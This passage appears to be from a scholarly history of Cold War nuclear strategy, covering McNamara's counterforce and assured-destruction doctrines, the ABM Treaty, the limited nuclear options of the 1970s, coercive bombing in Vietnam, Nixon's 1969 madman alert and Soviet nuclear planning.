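The Navy changed the Air Force's mind. *A Moment in Cold War History* (Burr, 2009) traces how Admiral Arleigh Burke and his staff came to argue for "finite deterrence", a force of about forty Polaris submarines with sixteen missiles each, aimed at a limited list of cities and command centres. In a 1957 report, the Navy estimated that the first ten weapons to arrive would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred. Early in 1960 Eisenhower's budget director heard that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, enough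 to ruin the Soviet Union, and asked why the country also needed other long-range missiles, bombers and overseas bases.

The question of what to target was dangerous for the Air Force because the Navy could threaten cities alone with its Polaris missiles, which were hard to find but not very accurate. Destroying Soviet weapons while sparing cities required bombers and accurate land-based missiles. The Air Force had first tried to get command of the submarines. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, General Glenn Kent recalls advising his superiors to drop that demand and ask instead for a single war plan, drawn up by a joint staff under SAC's commander. They got the plan, which became the SIOP. Kaufmann's theory then gave the Air Force a case for its own weapons that the Navy could not easily borrow.

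In January 1961 McNamara attended an all-day briefing on a Pentagon study that was critical of counterforce. Burr thinks the speakers may have made a Polaris-based strategy sound better than the written report did. Soon afterwards Kaufmann briefed McNamara in favor of counterforce and made a deeper impression. Hitch and Enthoven had arranged that meeting, according to the website Weapons and Warfare, which dates it to 10 February.

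In January 1962 McNamara approved a new war plan, SIOP-63. As Njolstad (1994) describes it in *In Search of Superiority*, a president could now attack the Soviet Union without automatically attacking China and Eastern Europe, and could hold weapons back. The targets came in order:

1. Soviet nuclear forces
2. other forces away from cities
3. forces near cities
4. command centres
5. if necessary, cities and industry

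Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005) puts the share of weapons aimed at cities and industry at 18%. In a June 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, McNamara said publicly that the aim in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population".

In no other episode in this history did a strategist's idea enter a war plan so directly. The idea was humane in principle, and the old SIOP was monstrous. But Njolstad points out that even the smallest option in SIOP-63 would have used hundreds of warheads and killed tens of millions of people, because bases and towns stood close together. For the plan to work, Soviet leaders also had to notice that their cities were still standing while hundreds of warheads fell on their country, believe that the cities would continue to be spared, and hold their fire as they lost the weapons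 they were keeping in reserve. Because the plan targeted Soviet weapons, it also gave a frightened Soviet commander more reason to launch early, as Schelling's theory of surprise attack implied.

Wohlstetter and Rowen, at RAND, had also questioned in 1959 whether a country that could already deter a surprise attack needed the means to attack enemy forces if deterrence failed, and whether such attacks were feasible. The French and other allies wanted the United States to answer any attack on Europe with its whole arsenal, and talk of fighting a nuclear war like an ordinary one alarmed many Americans.

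### Why counterforce had no ceiling

The Air Force liked the Ann Arbor speech and responded by asking for many more missiles. In a 1996 interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), Kaufmann recalled that SAC asked for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and that McNamara kept asking him, "What's the ceiling on this thing?"

Targeting Soviet missile silos set no limit on the size of the American arsenal. If a missile has an even chance of destroying a silo, the United States needs four missiles to be about 94% sure of destroying it. Five hundred Soviet silos then require 2,000 American missiles, and another 500 silos require another 2,000. The Soviets would in effect be setting the American budget, and the ratio would favour them because each new silo would require four more American missiles. Targeting cities does have a limit, because a country has a fixed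 number of large ones.

McNamara had seen the trouble coming. In the autumn of 1961 he set out his plans in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. By 1967 the Air Force wanted 2,300 Minutemen in silos and 300 mobile ones. He proposed 900 and 100. The services' requests for missiles and bombers would cost about $10 billion more than his over five years, and he told Kennedy that the money would run into "strongly diminishing returns". His staff had calculated what each force would destroy in 1967, after a well-planned Soviet attack. These are the middle estimates:

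| Soviet targets | Destroyed by McNamara's force | Destroyed by the services' force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial floor space in cities | 79% | 79% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% |
| Supporting airfields | 72% | 96% |
| Nuclear storage and production sites | 46% | 79% |
| Missiles in hardened silos | 7% | 25% |

The first two rows support McNamara, but the rest don't. The extra weapons did much more against most military targets, which were the targets of counterforce. McNamara could still reply that either force would leave at least three-quarters of the silos intact, so the Soviets could destroy American cities in either case. That argument is sound, but it is an argument against counterforce, which he was then making the official strategy.

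In the same memorandum he rejected a small force that could only destroy cities, because deterrence might fail and because such a force would do little to protect allies. He also rejected a force able to disarm the Soviet Union, because the Soviets could defeat it cheaply with submarines and scattered silos, and because trying to build it might provoke an arms race.

### Assured destruction as a budget rule

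McNamara needed a reason to stop expanding the arsenal. He found it in assured destruction, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after absorbing a surprise attack. In August 1963 his department used the idea in a paper to justify 1,200 Minuteman missiles. In comments that the State Department has published, an official raised objections to the paper and expected Enthoven to respond by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

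The fullest version went to President Johnson in December 1964, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. McNamara thought it reasonable to assume that killing about a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be intolerable to any government. He then gave the expected damage from different numbers of one-megaton warheads arriving on Soviet cities. The last column below, calculated from his figures, shows the damage each further hundred warheads would add.

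| Warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Extra deaths per further 100 warheads, as a share of the population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 11 points |
| 200 | 19% | 65% | 8 points |
| 400 | 28% | 74% | 4.5 points |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | 2.8 points |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% | 1.5 points |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% | 1 point |

The returns from additional warheads fall because the attacker targets the biggest cities first. Beyond about 850 warheads, each additional one-megaton warhead hits a town of fewer than 20,000 people. The 1957 Navy report had made the same point with smaller numbers, and McNamara had turned down the Navy's strategy in 1961.

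Four hundred warheads are just enough to meet both thresholds, and "400 megatons" became the usual answer to how much was enough. Nobody had studied what would deter Soviet leaders. The thresholds are roughly where the damage curve flattens, and Enthoven and a colleague, Wayne Smith, later gave different ones, 20 to 25% of the population and half of industry. Kaufmann called assured destruction "a white lie" and "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily".

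The rule would have justified a much smaller arsenal than the one McNamara built. He estimated in 1964 that the missiles he had already ordered could still kill 105 million people and destroy 78% of Soviet industry after a Soviet first strike, without the bombers. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967, he said that the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert alone, averaging over a megaton each, and admitted that the American lead was larger than the country needed.

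The land-based force stopped growing at 1,054 missiles, made up of 1,000 Minutemen and 54 larger Titans. McNamara had proposed 1,000 Minutemen in 1961, two years before he adopted assured destruction, so the number cannot have come from that rule. David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) gives a more plausible explanation. White House staff had told Kennedy that 450 missiles would do as well as the 950 McNamara was then asking for. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered".

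Politics probably kept McNamara from settling on fewer than 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the analysis helped him refuse the Air Force, which wanted at least two and a half times as many. He could have refused on grounds of cost alone, especially once the Vietnam War began to strain the budget. But he had to refuse every year, to generals with friends in Congress, and a standard that did not rise each time the Soviets built a silo made this much easier. Theory therefore deserves some credit for the restraint. However, the cap covered missiles and not warheads. By 1966 McNamara was planning to put multiple warheads on 400 of the Minutemen. At three each, the same 1,000 missiles would carry 1,800 warheads.

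### The war plan stays the same

McNamara never rewrote SIOP-63 to match assured destruction. Njolstad, citing McGeorge Bundy, suggests that this was deliberate, because McNamara could control SAC's purchases more easily if he did not also challenge its targeting. General Russell Dougherty, who later commanded SAC, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "We never targeted cities", though he accepted that tens of millions of civilians would have died in attacks on military targets. His denial is hard to reconcile with the last item on SIOP-63's list, but he was right that the officers had not adopted McNamara's doctrine.

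From the mid-1960s, the United States had one nuclear strategy for deciding what to buy and another for fighting. The first, assured destruction, affected budgets, speeches and treaties. If war had come, American officers would have carried out a plan much closer to Kaufmann's 1961 briefing, with far more weapons.

### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

McNamara also used assured destruction to argue against defending American cities. The Army wanted to deploy Nike-X, a system of radars and interceptor missiles, and the 1964 estimates made it look attractive. A balanced programme of shelters, interceptors and attacks on Soviet weapons, costing $30 billion, might cut American deaths from 163 million to 41 million if the Soviets delayed their attack on cities. McNamara objected that the Soviets would respond, and that they could cancel the gain for substantially less than the United States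 would spend to achieve it.

Suppose the Soviets believe they need to be able to land 200 warheads on the United States. If the Americans have no defence, the Soviets build 200. If the Americans build a system that stops half, the Soviets build 400 so that 200 can still land. Both countries have spent more without becoming safer. If the system then stops only a quarter of the warheads in a war, 300 land, which is 100 more than if the Americans had built no defence.

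This argument depends on how the other side reacts. McNamara's evidence came partly from his own reaction to Soviet defences. By 1966 the Soviets were building a missile defence around Moscow, and in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* he recommended fitting submarine missiles with multiple warheads and land-based ones with decoys, so that enough warheads would get through. It was less clear whether the Soviets reasoned the same way, and their build-up continued after they had agreed to limit defences.

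When the Joint Chiefs met Johnson in Austin on 6 December 1966, missile defence was one of their five unresolved disputes with McNamara, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966). McNamara's own paper on *Production and Deployment of the Nike-X* listed Moscow's missile defences, faster Soviet missile-building and Chinese nuclear tests as reasons the government could no longer put off a decision. In the *Mutual Deterrence* speech he explained at length why a large defence against the Soviet Union would only feed an arms race, and then announced a small defence against China.

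The historian James Cameron uses presidential recordings and declassified papers to explain this oddity in *The Double Game* (2018). Johnson faced an election in 1968 and did not want Republicans to accuse him of leaving an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) gap, as Kennedy had accused them of a missile gap. Cameron's account of Nixon casts more doubt on the idea that theory produced the ABM Treaty. In private Nixon wanted superiority and disliked the doctrine of mutual vulnerability. But people living near the proposed sites opposed the nuclear-armed interceptors, and the Vietnam War had turned many senators against new weapons. In August 1969 Nixon's version of the system survived in the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote. He could not rely on Congress to pay for a large defence, so he bargained it away while the Soviets would still give something in return, and defended the treaty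 with arguments he did not believe.

The treaty, which Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, allowed each country two defended sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a different reason for Nixon's signature, that he accepted that extra missiles could easily overwhelm the defences of the time. The two explanations are compatible, because a president can think that a particular defence won't work without thinking that it would be wrong to have one that did.

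Cameron's evidence makes it very doubtful that Nixon signed because of strategic theory. The theory still contributed, because the scientists and senators who fought the system had learned from McNamara and the arms controllers to call defences destabilising. Even without their arguments, the United States might well have dropped an expensive system that did not work. But without the theory, it is hard to see who would have thought of a treaty in which two governments promise not to defend their own cities. The treaty did not settle the matter. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, finds that neither superpower ever reached a lasting consensus that mutual vulnerability was inescapable, and that both kept looking for ways out.

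### The return of limited options

In 1970 Nixon asked Congress whether a president under nuclear attack should have only "the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians". SIOP-63 had offered more choices than that, but all were enormous attacks. James Schlesinger, who had directed strategic studies at RAND, became defence secretary in 1973. On 17 January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which ordered plans for limited nuclear attacks. Civilian officials then directed commanders to prepare options ranging from limited to major strikes. *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (National Security Archive, 2020) includes their directive.

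The aim was what strategists called escalation control. American forces would attack some targets but spare others that Soviet leaders valued, including their centres of government, so that the leaders still had something to lose. Planners would stop targeting "population per se" and instead target whatever the Soviet Union would need in order to recover faster than the United States, but most of that was in cities.

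Jimmy Carter came to office hoping to cut nuclear weapons sharply, but he went further than Nixon in planning for nuclear war. On 25 July 1980 he approved Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which called for the ability to fight a nuclear war for weeks or months, with Soviet forces and the means of political control as the main targets. His defence secretary, Harold Brown, called this the countervailing strategy and said it was "less of a departure from previous doctrine than is often claimed".

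Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, a chapter of her book *Prisoners of Reason*, blames game theory for the turn from assured destruction to preparing to fight and prevail in a nuclear war. In her account, Schelling defended mutual assured destruction while modelling the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side would most like to dominate the other even if the other were sure to cooperate. She argues that this model fatally weakened his defence. Assured destruction rests on a promise to retaliate after deterrence has failed, when killing millions of people could no longer achieve anything. A strictly rational player would not keep that promise, so a strictly rational enemy would not believe it. Anyone who accepts game theory as a complete account of rational choice must then seek the ability to fight and prevail at every level of violence. In her account, the threat was least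 believable under Carter, because nobody could imagine so scrupulous a man ordering the deaths of a hundred million people, and his advisers turned to Schlesinger's doctrine.

Amadae identifies a real weakness in assured destruction, but it can be shown without the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the Soviets destroy some American missile bases. If the president does nothing, his loss is 20. If he attacks Soviet cities, the Soviets reply in kind and his loss is 100, so he would rather do nothing, and the Soviets know it. Suppose he also has a limited reply that would cut the loss to 10 if the war stopped there, but would lead to the loss of 100 if it didn't. He should use it if the chance of all-out war is below about 11%. Neither side in this example wants to dominate the other. The case for limited options depends on someone being able to judge whether the real risk would be above or below that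 threshold. Nitze's "mug's game" remark of 1961 was a guess that it would be above.

Kaufmann had made the point about credibility without game theory in 1954. Schlesinger also made it without game theory, saying that the credibility of a threat to destroy every Soviet city would be "close to zero" against a country able to do the same. The timing also fits poorly with Amadae's argument, because Field finds that leading analysts were losing faith in game theory as a guide to nuclear strategy by the end of the 1960s, some years before NSDM-242. Amadae herself notes that the war plan had contained most of the same military targets since 1962.

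There are simpler explanations for these directives. By the early 1970s the Soviets had as many missiles as the Americans, so a threat of all-out war to defend West Germany was harder to believe than ever. Multiple warheads gave planners more weapons than there were cities to target, and better computers let them write more plans. Njolstad also cites the conservative turn in American politics and growing fear of Soviet strategy. Amadae's argument is a weak explanation of why two presidents signed the directives. It works best as an account of why assured destruction was hard to defend among people trained in rational choice.

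Defenders of the options argued that if a government plans only for an all-out exchange, it will get one. Critics worried, as with Kaysen's Berlin plan, that a president who has a small nuclear option may use it. No president did, so the record doesn't show whether the options made war less likely. But the new plans called for accurate missiles that also threatened Soviet silos, which by Schelling's reasoning gave the Soviets more cause to fire early in a crisis.

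### The dispute over influence

Historians disagree about how much the strategists mattered. Kaplan thinks RAND taught a generation of officials how to think about the bomb. Bruce Kuklick, in *Blind Oracles* (2006), thinks the strategists mostly supplied respectable reasons for decisions politicians had already made. Marc Trachtenberg and Francis Gavin focus more on the presidents, who they think reasoned about nuclear weapons for themselves, starting from political problems such as Germany.

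Kaplan's best evidence that strategists influenced policy is SIOP-63. Kaufmann briefed McNamara before McNamara changed the war plan, the new plan reflected the briefing, and the Air Force's own habits would not have produced a policy of sparing cities. A different briefer might have persuaded McNamara to favour Burke's submarines.

The missile numbers fit Kuklick's view better. McNamara justified 1,000 Minutemen in 1961 as a force for attacking Soviet weapons, and a few years later justified the same 1,000 as a force for destroying Soviet society. The Cato Institute (2013) draws the harsher conclusion that American nuclear policy rested on "myths invented to manage Pentagon politics". Yet Kuklick's view doesn't easily explain why McNamara changed his argument. If doctrines were only decoration, he would have had no reason to drop "no cities". He dropped it largely because the Air Force took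 it seriously and used it to justify larger budget requests, so a rationale adopted for convenience could still be used against him.

Trachtenberg and Gavin are most convincing about the presidents. Johnson approved a missile defence that his defence secretary had just argued against, and Nixon gave one up for reasons that had little to do with stability. Concern for allies runs through the whole period, from McNamara's rejection of a minimum force to Schlesinger's limited options, and would have existed without RAND. Their approach explains the form of the decisions less well. Nixon wanted a deal on missile defence and McNamara wanted a limit on missiles for political reasons, but analysts supplied the 400-megaton yardstick and the case for leaving cities undefended.

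McNamara trusted this kind of calculation well beyond nuclear weapons. While he was setting the number of Minuteman missiles, his department was trying to calculate how much bombing would make North Vietnam give in.

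## Coercive bombing and nuclear threats in the Vietnam War, 1964–1969

The United States used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but the war belongs with the nuclear crises because writers cite it more than any other event as an attempt to apply Schelling's bargaining theory. North Vietnam was supporting the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas fighting the American-backed government in the South. From March 1965 to October 1968, American aircraft bombed the North in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, which was meant to make its leaders end that support. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, senior officials wanted the bombing to bring the government in Hanoi to the bargaining table and did not expect it to win the war. A year after the campaign ended, President Nixon tried to frighten Hanoi and Moscow with a secret nuclear alert.

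### What compellence requires

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from using the power to hurt, which works only if the victim decides to comply. Compellence uses the power to hurt to try to make an opponent act or stop acting. In graduated pressure, the threatener increases the pain in steps and always holds more in reserve.

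In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explained why compellence is harder than deterrence. A compellent threat needs a deadline that gives the opponent enough time to comply but not so much that he can ignore the threat. He must also know what to do and believe that doing it will end the pain without bringing new demands. The threatener must be able to keep up the pressure until it works. Schelling remarked that it would be useless to bomb North Vietnam for six weeks and promise to stop once the Vietcong had been quiet for six months. The opponent must also lose less by complying than by holding out, and bombing makes this harder to achieve because any concession then looks like surrender.

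Suppose Hanoi would count giving up the war in the South as a loss of 50, and the bombing does 2 units of damage a month. Hanoi should give in if it expects the Americans to keep bombing for more than 25 further months, and hold out if it expects them to stop sooner. Doubling the bombing cuts this threshold to 12.5 months, as long as the North still has enough left to destroy. The damage already done does not affect the choice, because giving in would not undo it.

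### McNaughton's question

The main evidence that Schelling's theory reached the people planning the bombing is his friendship with John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest advisers on Vietnam. They had worked together on the Marshall Plan in Paris. According to Sent, Paul Nitze offered Schelling a Pentagon job when Kennedy took office. Schelling declined, recommended McNaughton, and promised to advise him on strategy.

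In 1964 McGeorge Bundy wanted a plan to put gradual pressure on North Vietnam, and McNaughton went to Schelling for help. In Fred Kaplan's account of their talk, McNaughton asked what the United States should want Hanoi to stop doing, how Washington would know that Hanoi had obeyed, and what would keep Hanoi from starting again once the bombing ended. They discussed this for more than an hour and found no good answer. Schelling advised that any bombing should last no more than a few weeks, but Rolling Thunder lasted more than three and a half years.

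Kaplan concluded in a 2005 article that Johnson and McNamara had "adopted Schelling's concept". History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War* reproduces the article's opening. Sent agrees, relying heavily on Kaplan. But Daniel Ellsberg, who worked for McNaughton at the time, thought it "highly unlikely" that officials had consciously applied the theory. Ellsberg (1970) pointed out in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* that General Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow of the State Department had proposed coercive bombing in 1961. He thought Schelling had put into analytical form what many officials already assumed.

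The dates support Ellsberg. In March 1964 Johnson ordered preparations for "graduated overt military pressure" on North Vietnam, according to the CIA's Harold Ford. Sent says McNaughton approached Schelling after August, when the United States bombed the North in reprisal for two reported attacks on its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second attack, which prompted the raid, almost certainly never happened. Schelling later praised the raid as "an expressive bit of repartee".

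Ellsberg thought the Cuban missile crisis was a more likely inspiration. McNamara had backed the blockade as limited pressure that he could increase as needed, and McNaughton's plan for Vietnam, which he called "progressive squeeze-and-talk", followed the same reasoning. In both cases the Joint Chiefs wanted a heavy attack at once. Their advice had looked wrong after Cuba, so officials had a reason to discount it in 1964.

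Schelling's ideas probably reached the Pentagon through McNaughton, and may have made gradual bombing seem more controllable than it was. But Johnson's advisers feared that South Vietnam was about to collapse, and most of them wanted to bomb. They would very likely have bombed without the theory, perhaps sooner and more heavily.

### The games that forecast failure

Rostow had the clearest theory of why bombing would work. He argued in February 1964 that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, "has an industrial complex to protect" and would restrain the Vietcong to save it. Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* describes how a group of officials under Robert Johnson of the State Department examined this idea. In March they reported that Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories. They expected Hanoi to respond to bombing by escalating, and warned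 the government to decide beforehand how far it would go if the bombing failed, but their report had no effect.

In April 1964 the Joint Chiefs' gaming agency played SIGMA I-64, a war game in which the American team bombed the North. The North kept fighting despite heavy damage, and the Americans had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China, and a retreat that would hurt their prestige. General LeMay complained that the game had been rigged. Two CIA officers who took part wrote privately that the Vietcong drew most of their strength from the South, so even a complete halt to northern help would not bring victory.

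Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the SIGMA wargames played between 1962 and 1967 kept producing the same forecast, although the players, rules and scenarios changed. After the 1964 game, George Ball, the under-secretary of state, asked Dean Rusk why the government was considering an air attack that the game had just shown to be ineffective. McNamara thought the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no sign that the results got past McNamara to Johnson.

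These games used the political method that Schelling had helped develop for the Berlin exercises, so analysts supplied a warning against the bombing as well as a rationale for it. Officials had some reason to be sceptical of the intelligence officers, whose April 1963 estimate had said that communist progress was "blunted", although they had softened a gloomier draft after policymakers objected. Still, the game's forecast was right, and the officials who dismissed it had no better evidence.

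### Was it a fair test?

The campaign broke most of Schelling's conditions, as a comparison with Cuba shows.

| Condition | Cuba, 1962 | North Vietnam, 1965 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear demand | Remove the missiles | Never spelled out |
| The opponent can meet it | Moscow controlled the missiles | Hanoi's control of the Vietcong was uncertain |
| A deadline | An answer within a day | None |
| The threatener can keep up the pressure | Strong public support | A divided public and nervous allies |
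| Complying costs less than holding out | Khrushchev lost some prestige | Hanoi would lose the war |

Ellsberg explains that Johnson's officials left their demands on Hanoi vague because they disagreed about them and didn't want to commit the United States to terms it might later have to drop. The vagueness also helped McNaughton's option win support from advisers who wanted different things. Johnson campaigned in 1964 as the man who would keep American boys out of an Asian war, which undercut his private warnings to Hanoi.

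Schelling admitted in 1966 that Washington might not have known what it wanted Hanoi to do. He suggested that a vague demand might be less humiliating to obey. When officials did write down terms, they asked for a lot. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records McNaughton's proposal for a bombing pause late in 1965. The bombing would resume unless Hanoi stopped infiltrating the South and directing the war there, withdrew the men it had already sent, and made the Vietcong stop their attacks.

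The bombing also hurt Hanoi's war effort too little to make it reconsider. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2017) notes that the guerrillas needed few supplies and that the North repaired its roads and bridges quickly. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military readers, points out that Hanoi was itself coercing the United States by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept. This follows from the arithmetic above. Hanoi only had to expect that it could hold out longer than American voters.

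Ellsberg called Vietnam a fair test of Schelling's theory, though a defender can say that nobody tried it properly. Ellsberg's reason was that officials and theorists shared the same picture of a duel between a president and a single foe, with little room for allies, factions or voters. This is slightly unfair to Schelling, who wrote that coercing a government may require a change in who holds power inside it. The theory's more serious weakness is that its conditions describe a good threat but don't show how much the opponent cares, and Washington's main mistake was misjudging how much Hanoi cared. McNaughton had asked the right questions, and he might reasonably have taken the lack of answers as a reason not to bomb.

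### The rationality of irrationality

Other threats fail because carrying them out would hurt the threatener too. Ellsberg analysed this in a public lecture in Boston in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) uses a game in which the victim chooses whether to comply or resist, and the threatener chooses whether to accept that choice or punish him. This version uses invented numbers and lists the threatener's payoff first.

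| | Threatener accepts | Threatener punishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim complies | 5, −5 | −95, −105 |
| Victim resists | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |

A rational threatener never punishes, so the victim should resist. But if the victim thinks there is a 10% chance that the threatener is mad enough to punish resistance, resisting has an expected loss of 10 and complying a loss of 5, so he should comply. A threatener can therefore gain by seeming irrational, which is what strategists meant by the "rationality of irrationality". Another of Ellsberg's 1959 lectures was called "The Political Uses of Madness".

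The trick is flawed because, as Schelling's point about assurances implies, a madman might also punish a victim who complies. If the victim puts that chance at 7%, complying has an expected loss of 12, and he should resist after all. The threatener has to seem mad enough to carry out the threat while still convincing the victim that he would keep his promise to spare him if he complies.

Schelling illustrated the idea with an anarchist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, whom the police leave alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off. He doubted that the idea suited the United States. A responsible government, he wrote, "can hardly cultivate forever the appearance of impetuosity". He argued that a country spending $50 billion a year on defence should have something better to rely on than guesses about a president's temper.

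### The alert of October 1969

During the 1968 campaign, Nixon told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war, which he called his madman theory. Common Dreams' *Nixon's Madman Strategy* (2005) quotes his prediction that Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris within two days, "begging for peace". The wording is uncertain because Haldeman published the conversation ten years later, but a document from the time confirms the general idea. According to the National Security Archive (2023), Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a Pentagon official in 1972 that the president wanted the other side to "think we might be 'crazy'".

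In 1969 Nixon privately gave Hanoi until 1 November to make concessions, and his staff planned a heavy attack if it refused. He dropped the attack and ordered the nuclear alert instead. For nearly three weeks in October, nuclear bombers stood at higher readiness, and air defences, missile submarines in the Pacific and warships took similar steps, according to a National Security Archive summary reprinted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 11. Oktober 1969*. In the last stage, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over Alaska. Suri's *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* calls this stage by its code name, Giant Lance.

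Sagan and Suri conclude in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that Nixon meant the 1969 alert to convince Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war. He hoped that the Soviets would press Hanoi to settle. But FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified files could not definitively explain the alert. Kissinger told Suri decades later only that "Something had to be done". Some scholars suspect that Nixon also wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China, since Soviet and Chinese forces had fought on their border that year.

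Moscow showed no concern about the alert. The Los Angeles Times article *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests that the Soviets may not have noticed or cared, or may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed. Late that month the American and Soviet governments announced talks on limiting nuclear weapons, and Hanoi conceded nothing. By Schelling's standards the alert was a poor threat because it carried no explicit demand and the Soviets had to guess why it was happening.

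The October 1969 nuclear alert was dangerous mainly because so few Americans understood it. Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not know its purpose. Sagan and Suri found that officers resisted or ignored some orders and carried out others more vigorously than Nixon intended, to serve their own organisations' interests. A commander who doesn't know that an alert is a bluff may treat it as preparation for war, and the enemy may do the same.

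By 1969 both sides had many missiles in silos and submarines, so a deliberate Soviet first strike was unlikely by Schelling's formula. But those missiles also gave the Soviets little reason to believe that Nixon would start a nuclear war over Vietnam. The remaining danger was mostly of an accident, while Soviet forces were already tense about China.

### Theorists or Eisenhower?

Ellsberg gave two of his lectures to Kissinger's seminar at Harvard in 1959, so Kissinger, one of the two men behind the alert, had encountered the theory. But the historian Jeffrey Kimball, in History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, finds no sign that Schelling, Ellsberg or Kissinger recommended acting mad in the 1950s. Kissinger's 1957 book on nuclear weapons criticised deliberate ambiguity because an enemy might take it for weakness. Kimball thinks Kissinger accepted the idea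 of acting mad only while working for Nixon.

Nixon thought he had better teachers in Eisenhower and Khrushchev. He had been vice-president in 1953, when Eisenhower hinted that he might use nuclear weapons to end the Korean War. An armistice followed that July, and according to Haldeman, Nixon believed the threat had produced it. Historians are less sure, since Stalin had died in March and his successors wanted the war over. Nixon also admired Khrushchev, who he said had "scared the hell out of people".

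Nixon would almost certainly have tried the madman strategy even if Ellsberg had never lectured. The theorists had explained why such a bluff might work, but Schelling had also given good reasons for an American president not to attempt it. Schelling broke with Kissinger over the war, and in 1970 he and other Harvard scholars resigned as government consultants to protest the invasion of Cambodia.

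## Soviet nuclear planning, 1960–1985

Demonstration shots over Berlin, limited nuclear options and the madman bluff could work only if Soviet leaders interpreted a small move as a signal. For most of these years, Soviet planners had no theory of such signals. They expected a nuclear war to open with one enormous exchange, and they worried that American missiles would destroy their own before they could fire. Because the Soviet Union went through the same crises without a doctrine built on bargaining, it is the best available comparison for judging the American theorists.

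Much of the evidence comes from John Hines, a former American army officer who interviewed retired Soviet generals, analysts and weapons designers in the early 1990s. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) compared their testimony with what American analysts believed at the time. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected the interview records for the Pentagon.

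### Crushing retaliation

Marshal Vasilii Sokolovskii, a former chief of the General Staff, edited the best-known statement of Soviet doctrine, *Military Strategy* (1962). The book predicted that a war between the two blocs would be nuclear from the start and that the first strikes would go far towards deciding it. Until the mid-1970s the General Staff, which planned Soviet operations, usually divided such a war into two periods, a massive exchange of nuclear strikes followed by a land offensive through the devastated territory.

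The Soviet idea of deterrence was simple. General Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran the research institute of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines that planners rarely used the word. They spoke of "not allowing" the United States to believe that it could strike without suffering a devastating reply, or to feel secure enough to impose its will in Europe or pursue adventures in the Third World. Soviet propaganda called Western deterrence "terror" and Soviet deterrence "restraint". Vitalii Tsygichko, who modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, thought the distinction meaningless because both relied on fear.

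Until 1980 the General Staff Academy taught that the Soviet Union would answer even a battlefield nuclear strike on any member of its alliance, the Warsaw Pact, with a full nuclear attack on the attacker's homeland. In practice, according to Tsygichko, nobody had planned a massive reply to a small strike. Vitalii Kataev had worked for years beside the handful of men who would have decided how to respond. When Hines pressed him on what they would have done if three American missiles had hit remote bases in Siberia, he struggled for some time and answered, "I just don't know."

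General Gelii Batenin told Hines and colleagues that his superior, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, opposed limited nuclear war in any form. According to Batenin, Ogarkov thought NATO would be more likely to start such a war if it believed the Soviets would fight one. Schelling could have made the same argument, since an opponent expects a large response from a country that visibly lacks a small option.

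The General Staff privately studied smaller nuclear replies from about 1978. General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of its main work on strategy, recalled scenarios in which the Soviets answered twenty American strikes with fifteen or thirty. One package sent six missiles to Europe and two to the United States, so that the Americans would not escape attack. He admitted that the officers had no idea how such an exchange would turn out. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues that nobody had considered selective strikes "even in theory". Both men may have been honest, because the General Staff seems to have kept this work to itself.

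### Why the balance never looked stable

American arms controllers thought that two well-protected forces would produce strategic stability, but the Soviet officials Hines interviewed thought the balance was always about to shift. They measured a country's nuclear power by the number, explosive yield and accuracy of its weapons, and believed that accuracy multiplied the effect of the other two. They estimated that better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

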